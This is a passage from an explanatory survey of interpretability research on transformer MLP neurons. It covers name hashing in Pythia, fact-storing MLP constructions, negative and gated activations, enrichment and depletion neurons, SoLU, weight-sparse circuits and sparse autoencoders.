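Pure hashing in the early layers would scramble famous and unknown names alike, and the output would reveal nothing general about sports. Two results rule this out. First, the team trained a linear probe for sport on 80% of the athletes and tested it on the other 20%. With pure hashing, what the probe learned about some athletes would not help with the rest, so its accuracy should stay near chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5, partly because of the baseball neuron. Second, the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations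 of the same first and last names.

But the early MLP layers do more than add the effects of the first and last names. The team measured this with the four names from the proof. If a layer only added these effects, the midpoint between its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would coincide with the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team divided the distance between the two midpoints by the distance they got when they replaced the mismatched names with arbitrary unknown names. A score of 0 means that the layer only adds the effects, and a score of 1 means that the midpoint for the mismatched names is as far from the players' midpoint as the midpoint for unknown names is.

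| What the team measured | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the trained MLP layers | mostly 0.6–0.7 |
| Outputs after shuffling the layers' weights | 0.2–0.4 |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 0.3 |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 0.5 |

Any nonlinear layer breaks up sums to some extent, so the useful comparison is with shuffled weights. That comparison suggests training made the layers better at separating names that share a part. The scores were about the same when the test started from unknown names instead of real athletes, as expected if the layers hash names. These results show only that hashing is one of the things these layers do.

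In a further experiment, the team removed from each athlete's residual stream everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, about 1,500 of the 2,560 dimensions. The baseball neuron still achieved an AUROC of about 60% on what was left. This seemed to show that the neuron responds to information unique to each player, but the team later saw a simpler explanation. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the other players' vectors do not capture that direction perfectly, so some of it survives the removal and the neuron could be responding to it.

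Strict versions of single-step detokenization and hashing both fail. The team ended up favouring a partial version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. This version fits all the results, but it is so flexible that the team found it extremely hard to test. They say they "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the five layers. They know the inputs, the outputs and roughly where the computation happens, but they can't explain what most of the neurons contribute or what the intermediate vectors mean.

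After layer 6, a linear classifier can still read the sport from directions in the residual stream. Dictionary learning searches for such directions automatically, but finding the direction for "plays baseball" would not by itself explain how thousands of neurons produce it from a name.

### Storing facts without readable neurons

Another way to investigate factual recall is to build an MLP layer that stores facts and examine its neurons. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) treat a fact as a link between two vectors, such as one for "France" and one for "Paris". The layer stores the fact if, given the vector for "France", its output has a larger dot product with the vector for "Paris" than with the vector for any other answer. A language model also chooses its most likely next token by finding the largest dot product.

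The simplest design uses one neuron per fact, but it wastes parameters. Choosing one answer out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, whereas one neuron in a model like Pythia 2.8B has more than 5,000 weights. If each parameter stores a fixed number of bits, F facts with V possible answers each need at least on the order of F log V parameters. Earlier studies found that trained language models use parameters at about this rate, which a design with one neuron per fact could not match.

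Dugan and colleagues' design does, for sufficiently well-separated answer vectors. It uses gated neurons, in which one of the two weighted sums passes through an activation function. The construction has four steps:

1. Give each answer a short code, a list of numbers made by multiplying an output vector for that answer by a random matrix.
2. Assign a separate group of neurons to each number in the code, and choose the weights inside the activation function at random.
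3. Solve a system of linear equations for the neurons' other input weights, so that each group's outputs add up to the correct number for every stored fact.
4. Use the random matrix again to turn the code into a full-sized output vector.

With 100,000 facts and inputs of 2,560 numbers, a group needs only 40 neurons, because their 102,400 adjustable weights are enough to satisfy 100,000 equations. If a code of 100 numbers distinguished all the answers, the layer would need one group for each number, or 4,000 neurons in total, compared with 100,000 for one neuron per fact. Every neuron would contribute to nearly every fact. Its gate would open in response to a random direction, and its other weights would come from solving equations that involve all the facts at once. We couldn't usefully say what such a neuron detects, even though we know exactly why it has those weights.

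The design can also approximate the same result with neurons that have no gate, so it isn't limited to gated models. Trained networks store the same facts with about one-twentieth as many parameters. A one-layer transformer could use the constructed layers to recall facts, but only after some changes to its architecture. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that these changes included removing the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP.

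A later construction by much the same group is simpler. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, choose both sets of input weights at random, before they know any of the facts. Neuron number r computes the product of two weighted sums:

a_r(x) = (p_r · x) × (q_r · x)

where p_r and q_r are its two random read directions. The facts affect only the write directions. If k_1, k_2 and so on are the input vectors and v_1, v_2 and so on are the answers, then

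w_r = a_r(k_1) v_1 + a_r(k_2) v_2 + …

Each fact adds a copy of its answer to every neuron's write direction, scaled by how strongly that neuron responds to the fact's stored vector. For a new input, the layer outputs a weighted sum of all the answers. Each answer's weight is approximately proportional to the square of the dot product between the input and that fact's stored vector, so the best-matching fact's answer dominates the sum.

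Squaring solves the problem with summed names. Suppose all first-name and last-name vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the layer stores "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. The table shows how strongly each input retrieves "basketball" with and without squaring.

| Input | Dot product with Michael Jordan | Dot product with Tim Duncan | Plain total | Total of squares |
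|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Squaring makes a full match count for more than two half-matches, so the correct names score twice as high as the others. Without it, the four names are indistinguishable. This version of the layer uses no thresholds, since multiplication is its only activation function.

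Each retrieval also picks up interference from the other stored facts. Garcia and colleagues show that, for F facts, m neurons and inputs of d numbers, the worst interference grows roughly with √(F log F / (m d)). The layer works as long as this interference stays below the signal from the correct fact. For input and answer vectors spread evenly in all directions, the number of parameters therefore only needs to grow in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Similar inputs, such as names that share a part, require more parameters. Inside a transformer, the correct answer must also score clearly higher than the others, because attention delivers a slightly distorted version of the stored vector. A version that fits the input weights to the facts instead of choosing them at random still needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP.

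Efficient fact storage therefore doesn't require readable neurons. Trained models may not store facts this way, though, and Garcia and colleagues leave that question open. The athlete study gives some reason to doubt that trained models work quite this way. Pythia's early layers respond more strongly to known names and already carry some information about sports, and we wouldn't expect either from neurons with random read directions. The baseball neuron would also be unlikely to arise by chance in such a layer.

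The facts may be stored outside the MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained small transformers, including their token embeddings. The models stored all of a subject's attributes in its embedding, and the MLP learned to select the requested attribute. When the researchers replaced every fact with a new random one and put the new facts into the embeddings, the unchanged MLP still retrieved many of them. Storing facts in embeddings could work for a person whose name is a single token, but it cannot fully explain how Pythia handles Michael Jordan, because other people with those names share the embeddings of "Michael" and "Jordan".

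## Negative inputs and gated neurons

Neurons are hard to read when thousands of them share a task, as in the athlete study, but the soft-threshold reading can also fail when only one neuron represents a feature. A GELU neuron still writes to the residual stream when its pre-activation is below zero. The gated neurons in most newer models also compute a second weighted sum, which can reverse or rescale their output.

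### Output below the threshold

At a pre-activation of −0.75, a GELU neuron adds −0.17 times its write direction to the residual stream. This is small compared with an activation of 3, but many neurons can be in this range at once. Suppose 1,000 neurons in a layer have an activation of −0.17 and write directions of length 1. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel, but their sum still has a length of about 0.17 × √1000 = 5.4. If each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with some common direction, the sum has a component of −17 along that direction.

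A neuron's negative outputs can carry information to later layers because they vary. A constant output of −0.17 would have the same effect as a change to the layer's output bias, but a pre-activation of −3 gives an activation of −0.004. The neuron can therefore give different outputs for two tokens that are both below its threshold. The order is reversed in this range, so the token with more evidence gets the lower output.

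Gurnee and colleagues treated GELU as essentially a ReLU in their 2023 probing study, but said they would be excited to see mechanisms that depend on GELU's negative values.

### Wasserstein neurons

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of such mechanisms in "Wasserstein neurons", whose pre-activations are far from normally distributed. To find these neurons, the researchers ran each model on Wikipedia text and rescaled every neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values would have to move to match the standard normal distribution. A neuron whose values form several separate clusters scores higher than one whose values form a single bell curve.

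Wasserstein neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this on random pairs of tokens, dividing the difference between a neuron's two pre-activations by the distance between the two input vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the top 1% of neurons on this measure were also in the top 1% by Wasserstein distance.

The paper's main example is neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, a plain GELU model. In a sample of 1,000 random token pairs, the ten that the neuron separated most relative to how similar their inputs were mostly involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of those ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative. GELU maps the more negative one to nearly zero and the other to a clearly negative output, so later layers can still distinguish the two tokens. Other neurons in the same layer separate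 "and", numerals or past-tense verbs from other tokens.

Kong and colleagues also counted such pairs among the neurons in each layer that separated similar inputs most strongly. In every layer but one, both values were negative in at least 30% of the most separated pairs. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on how often a neuron's pre-activation is negative. If the pre-activation is negative on 80% of tokens, both values will be negative in 64% of random pairs. GELU may also erase some of these differences, since it turns both −4 and −6 into almost exactly zero.

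### Removing the negative side

Interventions give better evidence that models use these negative values. Kong and colleagues set only the negative pre-activations to 0 in the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

All three models have gated neurons, and the intervention changed the weighted sum that goes through the activation function. That function is SiLU, which has a deeper and wider dip than GELU. Its lowest value is −0.28, and at an input of −3 it is still −0.14, compared with −0.004 for GELU. These models therefore have more negative output to remove than GPT-2 does.

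One control changed a random 1% of neurons. Another changed enough of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances to raise perplexity by the same amount, which required 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

The researchers tested the model's grammar with two collections of sentence pairs, BLiMP and TSE. In each pair, only one sentence is grammatical, and the model is correct if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. They also used eight multiple-choice tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading and truthfulness. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the eight other tests averaged.

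| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% Wasserstein | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| | 40% matched control | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1% Wasserstein | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| | 50% matched control | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1% Wasserstein | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| | 20% matched control | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Changing a random 1% of neurons moved the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points.

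In Llama and Mistral, changing the Wasserstein neurons lowered TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to guessing, while the matched control mainly hurt the other tests. Accuracy fell much less on BLiMP, which covers a wider range of grammar. Qwen shows the pattern only weakly, and the Wasserstein intervention hurt its other abilities slightly more than the control did.

The detailed results also suggest a link to grammar. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles. The early layers mattered most. Changing only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20 percentage points on words like "ever", which normally need a negation earlier in the sentence.

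The effect also appears in models without gating. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues made the same change to 5% of neurons at different points in training. The damage to grammar grew as the neurons' distributions moved further from normal.

Further controls compared the two sides of the activation function. Making SiLU exactly straight above zero hardly changed perplexity. Removing the positive side of the Wasserstein neurons did more harm than removing the negative side, so the positive side still carries most of the information. Reversing the sign of the negative outputs did more harm than either removal, raising perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277 when applied to 2% of neurons.

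Kong and colleagues conclude that both the sign and the size of these outputs matter. But the size of the intervention may explain part of the result, because changing −0.2 to 0.2 moves the output twice as far as changing it to 0. Replacing values with 0 also has the usual drawbacks of zero ablation. Replacing the negative values with their average would show more clearly how much of the damage comes from losing the differences between them.

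### The gated neuron

A gated neuron has two read directions, w_gate and w_up, and one write direction, w_out. For a normalised input x, it computes

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = act(g) × u

and adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The activation function, act, is SiLU in Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen, and GELU in Gemma. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) likewise describes each gated neuron by three weight vectors. Only g goes through the activation function, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out for Llama 3 8B and three other models. The up value, u, can therefore be a large number of either sign.

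This gives four combinations of signs:

| Gate value g | Up value u | Activation with SiLU | Activation with GELU | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.99 | Strong push along w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.99 | Strong push against w_out |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.32 | Weak push against w_out |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | Weak push along w_out |

So the same neuron can write either along w_out or in the opposite direction. If w_out raises the logit of "again", the neuron raises that logit in the first and last rows and lowers it in the other two.

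The size of the activation is ambiguous too. With SiLU, an activation of about 3.9 can come from g = 4 and u = 1, where the evidence at the gate is strong and the up value is modest, or from g = 1 and u = 5.4, where the evidence is weaker and the up value is larger.

Large activations mostly come from the top two rows. In a sample of 300 neurons from Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that large activations fall into two groups, both with a positive gate value but with opposite signs of u. Activations with a negative gate value are smaller, because SiLU never goes below −0.28 and GELU never goes below −0.17, but they can still be sizeable when u is large.

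The table also makes the results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen harder to interpret. If a neuron's gate value were always −1, SiLU would multiply u by −0.27, and the neuron would output a weakened copy of u with its sign reversed. Replacing the gate value with 0 would remove that copy, even though the gate had never distinguished between tokens. Some of the damage to grammar could therefore come from losing u, which can't happen in a plain GELU neuron because it has no second signal.

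### What survives of the threshold reading

The soft-threshold reading still works for the gate because g, like a plain neuron's pre-activation, is a weighted sum of evidence that goes through SiLU or GELU. In models without bias parameters, such as OLMo, the threshold has to come from the overlap between w_gate and the average input. Tuomi found that this overlap also supplies most of the effective bias in Phi-2.

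The gate controls how much of u gets through, so more gate evidence can lower the activation when u is negative. If g rises from 3 to 4, the activation rises from 5.7 to 7.9 when u is 2, but falls from −5.7 to −7.9 when u is −2.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation has meaning only relative to the write direction. Multiplying w_up by any nonzero number and dividing w_out by the same number leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream unchanged but rescales its activation. If the number is -1, the activation flips sign. The activation therefore lacks the fixed scale of a plain GELU neuron's, and a cut-off such as "fires above 0.5" depends on an arbitrary choice of scaling. Only the gate value has a fixed scale and sign.

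Gated neurons can still be useful units of analysis. For example, the roughly 100 neurons that controlled verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were gated.

Gating also makes some kinds of detection easier. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe neurons whose two read directions are nearly at right angles but detect the same concept. They call this double checking. For example, the read directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with a concept along (1, 1). A plain neuron that reads only the first coordinate responds whenever that coordinate is positive, while the gated neuron gives a large positive output only if both coordinates are positive. In OLMo-7B, a neuron that promotes "there" double checks for signs that the text is about to name a place.

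Multiplication also removes the restriction that prevented a single threshold from accepting both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan while rejecting the mismatched names. Suppose that "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to both g and u, and that "Tim" and "Duncan" each subtract 1. With SiLU, the activations are:

| Name | g and u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 3.52 |
| Tim Duncan | −2 | 0.48 |
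| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 |

A later neuron could separate the real players from the others with a cut-off of 0.2. The response to Tim Duncan depends entirely on the negative side of SiLU.

### Enrichment and depletion

Gerstner and Schütze also sorted the gated neurons of 12 models by the cosines between each neuron's write direction (w_out) and its two read directions (w_gate and w_up), counting directions as unrelated if their cosine was between −0.5 and 0.5. An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects to the residual stream, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. Only the size of the cosine between w_gate and w_out matters, because its sign depends on the arbitrary choice of sign for w_up and w_out.

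| Cosine of w_up and w_out | w_out related to w_gate | w_out unrelated to w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might have w_up and w_out both pointing towards "review", and a gate that detects that the next word should be a verb. When the gate is open, the neuron adds more of "review" if the stream already favours it, and pushes the stream further away if it points away from "review". A conditional depletion neuron does the opposite in both cases. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and the write direction could both concern "review", while u sets how much the neuron adds or subtracts according to whether a verb is likely.

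A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the two directions can still differ considerably. But that cosine is far above the 0.02 or so expected by chance.

The 12 models came from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and all followed the same broad pattern. Conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers. The last few layers tended towards depletion and contained most of the depletion neurons, though some models also had many conditional depletion neurons in the middle-to-late layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote in a direction related to one they read, rising to about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

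The cosines were rarely close to 1, so enrichment neurons seem to add related information instead of just amplifying their input. For example, one might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early-middle layers use such neurons to build up information about a subject, and that depletion neurons later remove what the model doesn't need for predicting the next token. They had not yet tested this by ablating the neurons.

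The order is different in models with plain GELU neurons. Gerstner and Schütze note that in GPT-2, the neurons that write against their own read direction are mostly in the earlier layers. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found a similar pattern in GELU models they trained. In models with 4 to 12 layers, nearly all neurons in the first half of the layers wrote against what they read, while between a quarter and a half of those in the later layers reinforced it. In a larger model with 405 million parameters, 83% of all neurons wrote against what they read, up from half before training. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this.

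They also found that classifying gated neurons from their weights can be misleading. If u increases by a small amount, the neuron's output changes by act(g) times that amount. When g is slightly negative, act(g) is also negative, so the output changes in the opposite direction from what w_up and w_out suggest. A neuron that looks like an enrichment neuron can therefore act like a depletion neuron on most text if its gate value is usually just below zero.

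Oh and colleagues measured the average effect over real text to take this into account. In their small and medium GELU models, the sign computed from the weights alone matched the measured sign for 96–99% of neurons. But in the first layers of OLMo-1B, which has gated neurons, neurons appeared from their weights to reinforce their input, while the measured effect was the opposite. Judged by the measured effect, the 16 strongest neurons in each layer of OLMo-1B mostly worked against their input, except in the last layer. This nearly reverses the order that Gerstner and Schütze found from the weights.

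The two results are compatible if "enrichment" describes what a neuron does when its gate is open. Consistent with this, Gerstner and Schütze report in *GLUScope* that the more closely a neuron's w_up and w_out aligned in OLMo-7B, the less often its gate value was positive. Many enrichment neurons may therefore enrich the stream on only a small share of tokens and have a weak opposite effect on the rest.

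### A neuron with four cases

GLUScope is a tool for examining the four sign combinations separately. For each neuron, it records how often each combination occurs in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text, and it saves the 16 strongest examples of each. Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate it on neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose weights make it a depletion neuron. Its write direction raises the logit of "again", and both of its read directions point away from "again".

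| Gate value g | Up value u | Share of tokens | Strongest activation | Pattern in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | – | 3.48 | None obvious |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | Next token often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | – | – | None obvious |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | 1.58 | "again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |

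The remaining two combinations together make up about 15% of tokens.

The weights are a poor guide to how often each case occurs. The two read directions have a cosine of about 0.72, so on random inputs g and u would have the same sign about 75% of the time. In real text they have opposite signs at least 67.7% of the time, probably because the average input to the layer pushes g and u in different directions.

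In the last row, the stream already favours "again", for example after "once", and both g and u are negative. SiLU turns the gate value into a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative u gives a positive activation. The neuron then makes "again" more likely, although one would expect it to suppress that token from its weights. An activation of 1.58 requires u to be below −5.6, because SiLU cannot go lower than −0.28.

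In the second row, the neuron lowers the logit of "again" where a different adverb comes next. This could help the model avoid "again" when it is plausible but wrong. Without an ablation, it is unclear how much either effect changes the model's predictions.

A researcher who looked only at the strongest positive activations would find examples like "door" followed by "often", which have no visible connection to "again". The strongest negative activations would show a pattern, but it doesn't obviously involve "again" either. The examples that explain the neuron's write direction have activations of at most 1.58 and occur when its gate is below the threshold.

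## Changing the model or the unit of analysis

When neurons are hard to read, researchers can train models with more readable neurons or describe an existing model using other units. To make neurons more readable, they have tried changing the activation function and forcing most weights to be zero. The main alternative to neurons is a set of features that a separate network learns. More recent work suggests that ordinary neurons are better units than many researchers had assumed, at least in models with gated neurons.

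### Neurons that compete

GELU acts on each neuron separately. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced it with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete. They took the sigmoid approximation to GELU and replaced the sigmoid with softmax, so that the gates of all the neurons add up to 1:

SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

Here z is the list of all the pre-activations in the layer, so the activation of neuron i is

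z_i × e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

The table compares the two functions in a layer of four neurons.

| Pre-activations | With GELU | With SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4.00, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

In the first row, the large values suppress the small ones, giving roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that has a neuron to itself keeps nearly all of its strength, as in the second row, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This difference creates pressure during training to align features with neurons.

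A SoLU neuron still has a soft threshold, but the other neurons determine where it is. The softmax gate is exactly equal to

sigmoid(z_i − log(sum of e^(z_j) over all the other neurons))

In a layer with 3,072 neurons, like those in GPT-2 small, if every other neuron has a pre-activation of 0, neuron i's gate is half open when its own pre-activation is log 3,071, or about 8. This threshold rises when other neurons receive more evidence, so the same evidence can open the gate on one token and leave it closed on another.

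### The ratings of SoLU neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models and ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They took 60 neurons from each kind of model at each of five sizes. For each neuron, a member of the team spent one or two minutes reading roughly 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

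| Models | Readable neurons, ordinary model | Readable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With only 60 neurons in each group, the gap in the largest model is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in the four smaller sizes combined is more than five standard errors. The result may be weaker in the largest model because its neurons represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

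The team later became more pessimistic about this measure because it relies on the strongest examples. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activations would usually also have one meaning at lower activations, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean large activations. SoLU is such a design, so the ratings covered the part of each neuron's range where SoLU was most likely to help.

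### Features that came back through LayerNorm

With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues added an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, which brought performance back to within about 5% of an ordinary model's, measured in equivalent model size.

But LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, which can undo SoLU's suppression. Consider a layer of eight neurons, leaving out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias:

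| Pre-activations | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 4, seven at 0 | 3.55 | 2.83 |
| Four neurons at 1, four at 0 | 0.37 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out feature about ten times weaker than the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then makes the two equally strong. A spread-out feature can therefore still have a large effect when no concentrated feature is present.

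LayerNorm also cancels the softmax's total, because that total divides every neuron's value by the same number:

LN(SoLU(z)) = LN(z × e^z)

The model would therefore make exactly the same predictions if each neuron computed z × e^z, without any competition before LayerNorm. The raters looked at the activations before LayerNorm, where the competition is visible, but the rest of the model receives them only after LayerNorm.

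To look for hidden features, one member of the team studied a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from across its range of activations. Far more of the weaker activations were on unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but the pattern is what one would expect if LayerNorm restored features that SoLU had suppressed.

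The loss of performance without LayerNorm is also evidence of superposition. If models work worse when they cannot spread features over neurons, and recover when they can, they probably rely on superposition. This evidence is indirect, since the extra LayerNorm could also have helped by making training easier. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many neurons in early layers that they had made almost no progress on before. They also warned that it could lead researchers to believe wrongly that they understand all of a layer's features.

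### Training most weights to zero

A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from all 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, giving each GELU neuron only a few connections.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the model. With so few connections, each neuron draws on only a few pieces of evidence, and it is harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

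To measure whether this made the models simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

1. Give every neuron, attention channel and connection point with the residual stream a switch that keeps or removes it.
2. Replace everything removed with its average over the training text.
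3. Train the switches to keep the task loss low while keeping as few parts as possible.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining parts.

The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

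The simplest circuit closes a quotation in Python with the same kind of mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals. One is positive at either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the quotation, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections do something else. Only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across all the training text.

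Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a row in a list. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head applies a threshold to that average. The average falls as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the small size of the circuit.

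The bracket circuit also shows that small circuits can use signals with more than two levels. One of its signals takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so describing it as only on or off would lose information.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but slow at picking out scattered ones. Training also leaves many neurons dead, meaning they never activate. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and on harder tasks the models still spread some concepts over several nodes. They do not expect weight-sparse training to produce frontier models. *the difference between activation sparsity,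 circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the main advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that the model's parts have few interactions, but that this comes at a "terrible cost" in training.

A sparse model could still help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar change, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

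Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new model. They approximate each weight matrix W of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A B

Each number passed from A to B becomes a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few. These units are inside the weight matrices, so they are not neurons, and the original GELU stays in place.

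Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way. After they briefly trained the nonzero entries, the model had a loss of 3.44 on web text. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed more than 100 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit they had found in the weight-sparse model barely hurt or even improved its performance, so that circuit was not necessary for the task. They had turned off the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues used, which may have affected this result. They also found that their own units interact, and they caution against assuming that each has a single meaning.

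### Small circuits that the model does not use

Pruning can produce a circuit that does a task differently from the original model. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of weight-sparse training on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was weaker on a third. However, several further tests cast doubt on the circuits.

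One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Learning this rule would not help a model predict stories. Pruning still yielded a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

Some nodes also changed meaning. In one pruned circuit, a node in an MLP layer's output distinguished questions from statements, but in the complete model it did not. This can happen because removing most of a model changes the inputs to everything that remains. The removal also shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left. When the LayerNorm divisors stayed at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

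The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many circuits evidently did this, because they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those same-gender sentences, so it must have worked differently.

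The problem lies in the pruning, so these results don't show that weight-sparse training fails. Most of the experiments also replaced removed nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages gave larger circuits in the replication, but those circuits might have been closer to what the model does.

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model as it is and describes its activations in new units. For an activation vector h, a simple SAE computes

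f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is usually much longer than h, but training keeps most of its entries at zero while making ĥ as close to h as possible. Each entry is called a feature, in the hope that it corresponds to one property of the text. The soft-threshold reading applies in much the same way to an SAE feature, which also adds up weighted evidence and a bias before a threshold. Unlike a GELU neuron's direction, an SAE feature's direction is explicitly trained to make the feature active only rarely.

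A transcoder is structured like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. It therefore replaces the neurons' computation, whereas an SAE only describes activations at one point. Researchers can then trace how one transcoder feature supplies evidence to another without having to trace through the original neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also write to several later layers.

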